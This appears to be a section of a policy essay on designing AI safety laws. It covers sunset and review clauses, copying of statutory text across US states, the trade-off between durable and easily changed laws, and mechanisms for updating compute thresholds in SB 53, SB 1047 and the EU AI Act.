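A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. In 1994, Congress banned many semiautomatic "assault weapons" for ten years. Congress did not renew the ban, so it expired in 2004 without its opponents having to win a repeal vote. In the 1970s, by contrast, many governments adopted sunset clauses to make themselves reconsider old programs, but mostly renewed the programs without much scrutiny.

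Patashnik suggests setting early expiry dates for programs that will quickly gain strong defenders, such as dental benefits for older people, and letting programs with scattered beneficiaries run for at least ten years. A frontier safety law has scattered beneficiaries, so a three-year sunset would be risky. A review clause is safer because it requires officials to study the law and recommend changes, but leaves it in force if nobody acts.

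Legislators can also put the expiry date on a concession to industry. Colorado's new law gives companies 60 days to fix violations after a warning, but only until 2030. After that, the law becomes stricter unless companies persuade legislators to extend the grace period.

### Similar text across states

States often copy each other's laws. The Minnesota House of Representatives reported that the state's deepfake bill combined Minnesota law with language from California and Texas. When laws match, a company can comply with several at once, which weakens the complaint about a patchwork of rules. A repeal in one state also achieves less, because companies still have to follow the same rule elsewhere.

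Similar laws are also easier to attack together. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute represented the same satirist in challenges to California's and Minnesota's election deepfake laws, though only the California suit has succeeded. Common text also gives Congress a clear target. The FRONTIER Act would override the duties that the laws of California, New York and Illinois share.

### The case for laws that are easy to change

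A durable law can preserve a mistake. In 1986, when storage was expensive and people rarely left emails on a provider's server, Congress gave weaker protection to emails stored there for more than 180 days. People now keep emails online for decades, but Congress has not removed the 180-day rule from the statute. In 2010, an appeals court held that the Constitution requires a warrant for older emails too.

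Merrill (2018), in *Interpreting an Unamendable Text*, argues that nearly unamendable texts are a problem, and wants legal change to come from new legislation and regulation instead of reinterpretation. There is also a democratic objection, since Freitas-Groff finds that many policies stay in place for reasons unrelated to what voters currently want.

These objections are especially strong for AI. Legislators in 2026 cannot know which risks will matter most in 2031, and a rule that suits today's models could burden harmless future models or miss dangerous ones. A law can also weaken because nobody changes it. Congress has left the federal minimum wage at $7.25 an hour since 2009, and inflation has cut its value every year.

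But laws that change constantly cause problems too, since companies will not build expensive safeguards for a rule they expect to disappear. Legislators can avoid much of the conflict between stability and flexibility by making some parts of a law easier to change than others. Whistleblower protections and the duty to report incidents can stay the same for decades, while computing thresholds and lists of dangerous capabilities will need frequent revision.

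### Updating a threshold without reopening the law

SB 53 covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Suppose better training methods cut the operations needed to reach the same abilities by two-thirds each year. After two years, a model that once needed just over 10^26 operations would need about 1.1 × 10^25, and the law would no longer cover it. If legislators have to pass an amendment to lower the threshold, lobbyists can use the same bill to attack the rest of the law.

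| Who updates the threshold | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An agency recommends, and legislators decide | SB 53 | Still needs a new bill |
| An agency sets the number by rule | SB 1047, the vetoed California bill | A new administration can raise it until it covers hardly anyone |
| The executive changes it unless legislators object | EU AI Act | Depends on the executive acting in time |
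| A formula in the law changes it automatically | Amounts that rise with inflation | The formula can become outdated too |

SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the computing threshold from 2027. SB 53 only requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. Biden's order had given the Commerce Department the power to set and update its thresholds, but that power ended with the order.

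The EU's method is a good compromise. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can change this number on its own without reopening the rest of the Act, and the change takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months.

Automatic formulas don't require an official to act, but they are hard to write for AI. A law could cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the computing power of the largest known training run. But developers often keep secret how much computing power they use, and one company's enormous run could exempt its competitors. A law could instead cover companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research each year. That threshold would go out of date more slowly, but the law would miss a small company with an unusually dangerous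 model.

A state could combine some of these methods. Its statute could set the threshold at 10^26 operations and let an agency lower it to as little as 10^25 after public comment, but never raise it. If a new governor's officials did nothing, the original number would still apply, and only the legislature could weaken it. But a threshold that can only fall might eventually cover many ordinary models, so the agency would also need the power to exempt types of model that tests have shown to be harmless.
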